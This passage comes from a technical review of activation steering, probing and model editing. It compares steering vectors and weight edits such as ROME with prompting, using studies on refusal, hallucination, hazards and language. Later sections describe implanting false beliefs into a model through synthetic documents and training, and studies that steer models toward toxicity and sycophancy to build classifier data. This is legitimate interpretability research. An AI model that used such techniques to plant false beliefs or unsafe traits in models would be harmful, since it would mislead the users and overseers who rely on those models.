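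### Are larger models harder to steer?

If steering grew weaker as models grew, it would be of little use for the most capable ones. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported such a decline. They steered refusal on multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, tried every layer and recorded the largest effect. They summarized the trend as

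y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost all of the decline is between the first two. The curve also has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so it would match many other declines equally well and says little about any fourth model.

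Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in larger models drowns out the steering vector. But they didn't tune the steering strength for each model, and the same strength may have relatively less effect in a larger one. In the Qwen3 comparison by Wu, Zhao and Chen, failing to adjust the strength helped create a false trend in the opposite direction. There may also be a ceiling effect, since a chat model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can't be steered to refuse many more. Consistent with this, steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at every model size.

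Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, offer better evidence that steering can work less well in larger models. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that contradict a source text. The smaller model consistently gave better results, which surprised them. They tried four ways of building vectors and ten strengths, so one badly chosen strength is less likely to explain the result. But they tested only two models from one family, so it is hard to know whether size itself was the cause.

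The same study found that steering can help generate training data for classifiers that detect unsafe replies. These classifiers need examples of unsafe replies, which safe models seldom produce. For three of the four behaviors, steering produced better training data than prompting did. But only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat prompting, so a developer who picked one at random would usually have done better with prompting.

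SteerScope's results appear to show the opposite trend. Of the 19 activation methods, 16 had a larger overall gain in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion one. The gain rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for difference of means and from 0.58 to 0.91 for HyperSteer. But SteerScope used layer 20 in both models, which favored the larger one, where that layer is near the middle.

The AxBench scores allow a fairer comparison because the layers tested are at roughly similar depths in the two models. Near the middle, the difference-of-means vector scored 0.297 in the smaller model and 0.322 in the larger one. About three quarters of the way through, it scored 0.178 and 0.158. These scores changed little with size, while the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 to 1.07. The gap therefore grew because the larger model followed prompts better. This fits the Qwen3 results, in which concepts were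 steerable at every size, and the Pythia results, in which the number of steerable concepts grows with size.

Large models may also counteract steering more visibly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself while the vector is still active. After steering pulls its answer off topic, the model stops partway through the reply and makes a better attempt. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in the smaller models. At that rate, self-correction can't explain much of a general decline in steerability, but it means that a vector that controls the start of a reply may lose control before the end.

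The benchmarks described here that directly compare prompting and steering only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. The most capable current models are far larger, so we can't tell from these benchmarks how large the shortfall is in them.

### How much of the gap can training close?

The difference of means may be an unfair test of steering, because it makes no use of what the model writes when someone adds the vector, whereas a learned intervention is trained on that output. In AxBench, the learned intervention ReFT-r1 closed 46% of the average gap between the difference of means and prompting. It closed 84% of the gap at layer 10 of the smaller model but only 27% at layer 31 of the larger one.

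Once trained, ReFT-r1 steers the same way as the difference of means, by adding one vector at one layer with a strength chosen in the same way. Only the direction differs, so nearly half of the original gap came from a poor choice of direction. That part of the shortfall was due to the method, since the model could already be steered better at the same layer.

A better choice of direction also helps sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labeled examples to select and name the features, and brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA on AxBench, a large improvement on the autoencoders' original average of 0.165. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting.

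For exact wording in SteerEval, the learned RePS vectors closed about 41% of the gap between the difference of means and a plain prompt. In SteerScope, A-PSR beat the main prompt on the AxBench score by 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one, though the two methods still differed in their side effects.

Which of these methods count as steering is partly a matter of definition. LoReFT, another learned method, changes activations in several layers without altering the original weights. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues group it with activation steering. In AxBench, it scored 0.701 at layer 10 of the smaller model, against 0.698 for prompting, so one could report that steering tied with prompting or fell short of it, depending on whether LoReFT is included. Learned methods reveal less about how a model normally represents a behavior, since training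 may find any change that makes the example replies more likely.

These steering methods also depend on having enough training examples. When Yang and colleagues gave A-PSR 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it fell behind the main prompt, which needed only a description of the concept. A-PSR's gain was 0.63 against the prompt's 0.79 in the smaller model, and 0.91 against 1.06 in the larger.

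## Why can a behavior be readable in the activations yet not controllable there?

In AxBench, probe weights were among the best tools for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering a model toward it. To see how this is possible, suppose each activation in a network consists of two numbers. The first number is 0 if a question is about something real and 3 if it is about something invented. A later layer makes the model decline to answer whenever the second number is above 1.

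| Question about | Activation |
|---|---|
| A real city | (0, 0.2) |
| A real chemical | (0, 0.6) |
| An invented city | (3, 0.3) |
| An invented chemical | (3, 0.5) |

A probe that reads the first number separates the questions about invented things from those about real things with an AUC of 1. The second number separates them no better than chance. The difference of means between invented and real is (3, 0), and adding it doesn't change the second number, so the model still answers every question. Adding (0, 1) makes the model decline all four questions, including the two about real things. The activations contain the information needed to decline only the questions about invented things, but nothing connects the first number to the second. No single vector can make that connection, because adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount.

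A trained model can easily contain information that is readable in the activations but doesn't affect the behavior. It may be a trace of the input that stays in the residual stream, or the model may use it for something else.

Researchers who work with probes warned about this long before steering became common. In a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, the experimenter gives words random labels and trains a probe to predict them. If the probe can learn these labels, its success on real labels may also come more from its own ability to learn than from the model. Amnesic probing, introduced in 2021, erases the information a probe found and tests whether the model can still do its task. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the task depends on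 the information.

### What a probe uses and what the model uses

Tiwari and colleagues looked for this mismatch in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and examined a probe that reads truth from its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each one lines up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

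They then removed features in groups of 16. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing those that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, though it moved the probe's reading about five times as far, and removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Many features that the probe weighted heavily thus had little effect on the answer. This is more informative than the first group's lead, which is unsurprising because they chose that group partly for its influence on the answer.

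### Perfect detection of invented entities

Galeone and colleagues compared a behavior where one direction both detects and controls with one where they found no such direction.

Intervening on the activations worked for the formatting behavior described earlier. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma 2-2B always wraps it in code markers, and it always leaves them out when told to. The vector for controlling this behavior came from the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for each token. The matrix has one row per token, and adding a token's row to the activation raises that token's score. Subtracting the row for the code marker from the row for JSON's opening brace gave a direction that separated the two formats. Adding this direction to layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply, which none of 100 random directions did. This case is easy because, so near the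 end of the network, adding the direction is almost the same as choosing the next token.

For the other behavior, they asked 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the invented questions. The difference of means also separated the sets perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the problem worse.

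They built a refusal direction from hand-picked tokens, favoring openings such as "No" and "cannot" over "Yes" and "The". They built a second detection direction in the same way, favoring cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "Paris". This direction also separated invented from real almost perfectly. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, compared with −0.06 for the difference of means. Unrelated directions in a space this large typically have cosines of about 0.02 in magnitude.

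The cosine between the hand-picked directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and was practically the same before and after instruction training. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the gap arises in pretraining. But the token lists may explain much of this stability. Both directions favor "I" and disfavor "The", while "It" is favored in one and disfavored in the other. The detection direction uses ten tokens and the refusal direction eight. If all the tokens' rows had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the overlap alone would give a cosine of

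(1 + 1 − 1) / √(10 × 8) = 0.11.

Real rows are less regular, but every model got the same token lists, so a stable cosine of this size may reflect the choice of tokens as much as how models represent what they know. The difference-of-means result is better evidence that detection and refusal diverge, though it still depends on the hand-picked refusal direction.

Control didn't fail completely, either. Adding the hand-picked detection direction with a coefficient of 15 reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model refused none of the real questions. Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction 15 degrees toward refusal:

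v = 0.966·v_detect + 0.259·v_refuse,

where v_refuse is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to v_detect. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions, such as a fictitious treaty. Only one of 55 real questions was wrongly refused.

This looks like a partial repair, but they didn't test the unrotated direction on the new questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the detection direction rather than the rotation.

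Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that the cosine between detecting and controlling directions predicts whether a behavior can be steered. Their two nearly perfect detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so the answer would depend on which one the experimenter used. For formatting, a detector built from activations was nearly at right angles to the vector that controlled the behavior. The two behaviors did differ in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector. The formatting direction detected its behavior almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated invented from real with an AUC of only about 0.7. Two behaviors are too few to make this a rule, and whether another measure of separability predicts steerability better is a separate question.

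### The best separator and the best vector

A model's system prompt, which sets its general instructions, can conflict with a user's request. For example, a developer may tell the model to reply in JSON while the user asks for plain prose. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 such pairs of instructions for *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Models followed at least 94% of the instructions when nothing opposed them. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time.

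A probe predicted which side would win from the activation at the end of the prompt, with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes). A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of wording reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points.

The researchers used four of the conflicts for steering. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent replies. Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one of the conflicts, raised it to 53.0%.

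The formula for the best-separating direction suggests why it steered so badly:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two outcomes and Σ describes how activations vary within each outcome. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in the first number, which has a variance of 4, and by 0.2 in the second, which has a variance of 0.01. If the two numbers vary independently, the formula divides each difference by its variance and gives (0.5, 20). That is sensible for sorting, because 0.2 is two standard deviations of the second number while 2 is only one standard deviation of the first. But as a steering vector, it pushes almost entirely on a number that normally hardly moves. Even a small push takes the activation outside its usual range, and the larger difference between the outcomes stays nearly the same.

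This could also explain why probe weights did so poorly in AxBench. It can't be the full explanation, because the successful vector was itself an average of probes. At a coefficient of 5, the four separate probes achieved between 11% and 26%, while their average achieved 39.5%. Averaging probably cancelled what was specific to each conflict, just as averaging over contrast pairs cancels what is specific to each pair.

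The 53% figure needs some qualification. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the vector only on the four conflicts that supplied the probes, each with the two instructions in both arrangements. In two of the eight cases, it had almost no effect. The automatic check for present tense looked mainly for past-tense verbs, so it accepted at least one reply that had slipped into the future tense. They also didn't steer with the plain difference of means, the usual choice, so we don't know whether the best separator was worse than an ordinary vector.

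### A signal that comes too late

A probe can read activations from after the model has made a mistake, but a steering vector has to act before the mistake to prevent it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%, so the activations did carry a signal, but a weak one.

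Liu tried 29 steering configurations, and none reliably improved accuracy on the exam's 1,273 test questions. Steering still changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined more closely, and in two of those it introduced at least twice as many errors as it corrected. As a check on the method, Liu used the same software to steer refusal, and this succeeded.

The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). This fits the idea that reading and controlling are separate, but only weakly, because nothing measured beforehand would correlate with the changes if steering altered individual answers more or less at random.

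Timing offers a more specific explanation. The probe worked on the last token of the finished answer. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's accuracy was 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. So the readable signal mostly developed while the model was reasoning. Steering with vectors from the end of the prompt also failed, as expected if there was little signal there to build them from.

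Liu also found signs that the model needs this direction. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did not. About 88% of the vector was shared with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers, so pushing activations along it may disturb the reasoning that the push is supposed to repair.

The depth of the intervention can matter in the same way. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a sparse autoencoder feature for unknown entities in Llama 3.1 8B, and steering with it increased refusals. Galeone and colleagues amplified a similar feature in Gemma 2-2B by up to 50 times, but refusals didn't change. In the Llama model, steering also reduced attention to the entity's name, so it may work by interfering with how the model looks up facts. The Gemma feature was in layer 22 of 26, and Galeone and colleagues found that the model needed little from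 its attention blocks after layer 16, so the lookup may already have finished by layer 22. The models differ too, so this is only a plausible reason for the conflicting results.

### What a near-perfect score can hide

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report one of the largest gaps between reading a behavior and controlling it. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model missed 79 of these hazards, although a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

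Basu and colleagues first tried to correct the misses with a sparse autoencoder, by setting the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 misses and undid none of the 65 correct detections, even at double the strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may just have been too weak to have an effect. They had also trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active at once, so it hardly separated one concept from another.

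The best method added the difference between the mean activations for caught and missed hazards at layer 23. With a coefficient of 10, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 detections. With a coefficient of 5, it corrected ten more cases than it spoiled, while a random vector of the same strength corrected 3 and spoiled 9, so the effect was probably not just noise. But the paper doesn't report whether steering caused false alarms in the harmless cases, and a vector that made the model call everything urgent would have scored perfectly on the measures it gives.

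The difference between the probe's 98% and the model's 45% is also less dramatic than it looks, because the 98% is an AUC, which measures ranking, while the 45% is a detection rate at one threshold. The 45% is also too low, because the scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that addressed a care coordinator instead, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's detection rate was 73%, so it had missed 39 hazards rather than 79. The steering vector came from the original labels, so it may partly represent the choice between the two ways of phrasing the advice.

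The probe may also have relied partly on differences in writing rather than on recognizing danger. One physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were real patient messages and mostly harmless. Labeling every physician-written case a hazard would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The probe scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, where an activation depends mostly on which words are in the text, and later layers added less than 0.02. Some of what Basu and colleagues describe as knowledge that the model fails to act on is therefore probably information that any classifier could get from the vocabulary and style.

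*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studies a behavior that Gemma 3 4B may not have. People tend to gamble more after a paper loss and less after a settled one, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of texts about open and settled accounts to build a direction at layer 18 of the model. The direction ranked the two members of a new pair correctly 91% of the time, and 81% of the time for prompts that asked the model to place a bet.

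Adding the direction didn't change the bets consistently. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by between 7 and 15 francs at every strength, including the negative one, which should have lowered it. The median change was zero at every strength.

The prompts didn't reproduce the human pattern either. Across 25 models, larger settled losses were followed by larger bets. Walsh and Barkett don't report separately how Gemma's own bets responded to the wording. If Gemma doesn't normally bet differently after a settled loss, there is no reason for a vector representing settled losses to affect its bets. The experiment shows that a model can represent a distinction without using it in a particular decision, but not that steering failed at something prompting could do. The researchers also tested only one layer and added the vector only at the final token position.

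### Output language as a counterexample

In many models, the language of a text is easy to read from a direction in the activations, and *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows that the same direction can control the language of the model's reply. The study covers seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters and pairs of languages drawn from English, Chinese and Spanish.

Srivastav used PCA to compute 150 components for each layer, kept the one that best separated the two languages, and set its sign so that adding it pushed the reply toward the target language. This differs from the use of PCA that may have caused problems for Crystal. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the component at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the reply Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length.

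Steering also did well against prompting in this model:

| Method | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 83% | 100% |
| Steering | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 95% | not needed: each method alone reached 100% |

Srivastav measured side effects in a separate test with 200 science questions. When told in the prompt to use Chinese, the model did so in 70.5% of its answers and got 85.5% of the questions right. With moderate steering, it used Chinese in 98.0% of its answers and got 80.5% right, mostly because it more often failed to give its final answer in a valid form. This difference in accuracy could be due to chance. With strong steering, every reply was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

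Control also depended on the layer. Steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 and had little effect in the early layers. Steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers.

Language may be unusually easy to control because it affects nearly every word of a reply. Once the first few words are in Chinese, they make the model more likely to continue in Chinese, which adds to the vector's effect. A decision such as the size of a bet depends on one or two tokens, so earlier words don't reinforce the vector's effect in this way.

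Transplanting activations from another run can also control a behavior where a vector has little effect. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a tiny transformer that answers questions about cause and effect. In some problems the evidence contains a misleading correlation. The model follows it, although a probe can read the true causal structure from the activations. Xun ran each problem again with the evidence blanked out, then transplanted the activations at the evidence tokens from that run into the original one. At the best site, this reproduced 89% of the effect of blanking out the evidence.

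Xun then replaced the transplant with a vector, made for each problem by averaging the difference between the two runs over the evidence tokens, and added it to the original run. The model's bias toward the misleading answer fell from 0.382 to 0.264, still well above the preset target of 0.08. The transplant and vector tests used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the activations at those tokens control the answer, and that averaging them into one vector discards something that affects it, perhaps the differences between tokens.

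### Correcting an error or producing a behavior

In several of these studies, nobody had shown that a prompt could get the model to do what the steering was supposed to make it do.

| Behavior | Result with a prompt | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out code markers (Galeone and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
| Reply in Chinese, not English (Srivastav) | 83% | 90% |
| Follow the system prompt (Balp-Straffon and colleagues) | At least 94% unopposed, 13% in a conflict | 53% in a conflict |
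| Refuse plausible invented questions (Galeone and colleagues) | Not tested | Rose from 13% to 60% |
| Flag missed hazards (Basu and colleagues) | Not tested on this model | 19 of 79 |
| Avoid lapses in reasoning (Liu) | No gain from ten prompts | No gain from 29 configurations |
| Bet differently after settled losses (Walsh and Barkett) | Not reported for this model | No consistent change |

In the top three rows, the model can produce the behavior when prompted, and steering also works at least partly. Steering fails most clearly in rows where prompting failed too or where nobody measured it. Those failures don't establish a control shortfall, because that requires a prompt that does better than steering. In Liu's results, for instance, the lapses were hard to correct with either prompting or steering. The model could still produce the right answers, since taking the most common of ten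 sampled answers raised its exam score by 7.4 points.

Correcting errors with a vector is harder than producing a behavior, for the same reason as in the example of the four questions about real and invented things. A vector can make a model answer in Chinese by pushing every activation the same way, but to correct missed hazards, it has to change the answer in some cases and leave it alone in others.

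Adding a fixed vector to the activations can correct missed hazards without causing false alarms only if the missed hazards already score higher than the harmless cases along the direction that controls the answer. Suppose a model raises an alarm when an internal score is above 0, and the missed hazards score −1 and the harmless cases −3. Adding 2 to every score corrects all the misses without causing a false alarm. If the harmless cases also score −1, any increase that corrects the misses causes a false alarm in every harmless case, even if a probe can tell the two groups apart along another direction.

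Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar one-sided effect when they removed the features that mattered to both the probe and the model. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The features influenced the model's answers, but removing them didn't improve its accuracy.

An intervention that adapts to each activation could avoid this limit. Liu trained a small network to adjust the activations, which raised the exam score by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right answers wrong. The gain is modest, but the network used the same examples of right and wrong answers that had produced the unsuccessful vectors.

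## Do edits to a model's weights fall short in the same way?

A change to the weights can be selective, unlike a steering vector, which shifts every activation by the same amount. An edit might change what the model writes about one landmark and barely affect other text. For single facts like this, the nearest equivalent to a control shortfall is an edit that works less well than stating the same fact in the prompt.

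### How ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a locate-then-edit method. The experimenter finds the layers that carry a fact, then makes a small change to one of their weight matrices.

To find the layers, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model normally predicts Seattle. They added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made Seattle much less likely. They then repeated the noisy run with one activation restored from the normal run and measured how much of Seattle's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the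 subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks, so they proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

ROME treats the last weight matrix of such a block, W, as a lookup table. The block turns the incoming activation into a list of numbers k, called the key, and adds the value Wk to the residual stream. Moving the Space Needle takes three steps:

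1. Average the keys that "Space Needle" produces after 50 short random openings. Call the result k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

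where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. W turns the Space Needle's key, (1, 0), into (2, 0), which leads to Seattle, and the search finds that (0, 3) leads to Paris. After the edit, the key (1, 0) produces an output that differs by (−2, 3). The key (0, 1) produces the same output as before. But a key of (0.6, 0.8), perhaps for another landmark in Seattle, gets 0.6 of the change, or (−1.2, 1.8), and that landmark may drift toward Paris too.

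For any key k, the block's output changes by c(k)·(v\* − Wk\*), where c(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). This is the steering formula with a coefficient that depends on the input. The coefficient equals 1 for the edited subject and should be near 0 for unrelated ones, so a ROME edit is much like a steering vector that switches on when a particular name appears.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for practically every original prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer a higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that moved Pierre Curie into medicine, the model generated text crediting him with the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one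 direction, so editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's famous landmark.

### Is the best place to edit the place where the fact is?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing, which was meant to show where to edit, barely helped predict whether edits to GPT-J would succeed. For each of 652 facts known to this 6-billion-parameter model, the paper compared the tracing result at a layer with how well the editing method ROME worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

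A ceiling effect accounts for some of this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the ceiling can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

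They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. An edit in one layer could then override what the others contribute, which is plausible because all layers add to the same residual stream. Causal tracing may also be too unstable to guide an edit to a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20.

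Here, as with probes that give poor steering vectors, finding information in a model doesn't show how to change its output. But the edits didn't fail the way those vectors did, since ROME usually succeeded even where tracing found almost nothing.

### Does the rest of the model's knowledge follow?

If Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. One of their edits gave the musician Prince a new sibling. The edited model should then include that sibling when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should also still name Prince's real siblings and give the same answer as before about who his mother is.

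They compared three editing methods, including ROME, with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. They counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across models and sets of facts. On randomly chosen facts, the prompt did much better than ROME:

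| Model | ROME | Fact stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 58.3% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 48.7% | 82.5% |

The edits also did more damage than the prompt did. On questions about the same subject whose answers should not have changed, LLaMA scored 38.9% after a ROME edit and 69.6% with the prompt. Most of LLaMA's failures with the prompt were non-answers such as "unknown". With ROME, a larger share of its failures were wrong answers or unrelated text.

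Facts about famous subjects were especially hard to edit consistently. On questions that follow logically from the edit, ROME in GPT-J scored 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because famous subjects have more related facts that need to change.

On these models, the prompt achieved more than weight editing and had fewer side effects, so editing had a control shortfall in nearly the sense used for steering. The models and editors are now several years old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

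### What happens when an edited model writes freely?

Early tests of editing also made it look more successful than it was. Many used teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct words so far before it predicts the next one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" is still given "Wilhelm", and earns credit if it continues with "Conrad". The tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything the model would have written after that didn't count.

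Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed both aids. They collected 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets, edited models to correct the ones they got wrong, let the edited models write until they stopped, and had another model judge the answers. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | Older style of test | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
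| Fine-tuning on the fact (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND (a second network computes the edit) | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE (facts in an added memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE (facts in an added memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average with free writing was 38.5%. Newer methods did worst, although the older tests had rated them at least as highly as ROME.

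Cutting off the answer affected scores more than teacher forcing did. In Llama-3-8b, with no instructions in the prompt, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to stop by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One repeated Röntgen's name over and over, and another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Many of these models had therefore acquired the new answer but could no longer express it cleanly. This resembles a steering vector that produces the right trait in incoherent text, and a comparison at equal side effects should count this failure against the edit. But Yang and colleagues did not test prompts that state the new fact, so 38.5% doesn't measure how far editing falls short of prompting.

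Edits also interfere with one another. After 1,000 edits in a row, models edited with ROME answered about 0.1% of the questions correctly. This may be because, as in the toy example, each edit slightly changes the output for every key that overlaps with its own, and a thousand such changes can add up. Plain fine-tuning did better, averaging 40.5% across three models.

An edit that survives later edits may still not survive later training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning generally weakens edits, even when the training data is unrelated to them, and that full fine-tuning destroys more edits than LoRA does. The model may also still hold the original fact. According to *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), some edited models answer correctly but return to the original fact when given carefully written prompts, partly because attention in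 later layers brings it back. One would expect this if several layers hold the fact and the edit overrides them without erasing it.

### How firmly does a model hold an implanted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and kept the best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer method that also changes selected weights directly. The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. It is ordinary training, so it does not count as weight editing as defined here.

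One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompting and document finetuning both affected the answers to indirect questions like these, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. This may be partly because AlphaEdit accepts only short statements, so the researchers had to break a background story of several paragraphs into many separate edits.

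Prompting lost its advantage when the researchers challenged the claim, either by telling the model to answer from common sense and first principles or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back. The trained model was less reliable on absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

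This test favors training in one respect. A prompted model has the claim in its system prompt, so it is sensible for it to drop the claim when a user asks what it really believes. A model trained on documents has no visible source for the claim. Evidence from the activations is also mixed. A standard truth probe mostly classified the false claims as true after either prompting or document training. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, detected most of them, missing only the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

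More recent work shows that training can make a fact in the prompt act more like one implanted in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then placed new false facts there. In 9% of its answers to simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These figures exaggerate the change, because the original model often followed the fact but said where it came from, which counted as a failure.

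Even after this training, the model gave in to pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. But it was better at telling real things from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false fact had damaged. This resembles the result with small regression models, which could use a task vector only after training had rewarded them for it. In both cases, how well the method worked depended on what the model had learned to do with it.

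### How far the comparison with steering goes

Weight editing shares several weaknesses with steering. Both can change the intended answer while damaging the surrounding text, both look better in tests that restrict what the model can write, and simple versions of both are usually less effective than a good prompt.

But an edit has to meet harder requirements than a prompt. A prompt supplies the fact in each conversation, close to the question, where the model only has to read it. An edit must work in every later conversation, including ones its designer never thought of, and survive further edits and training. A steering vector is closer to a prompt in this respect, because the experimenter adds it again in every run. A vector could therefore control anger well even if an edit for anger would stop working after fine-tuning.

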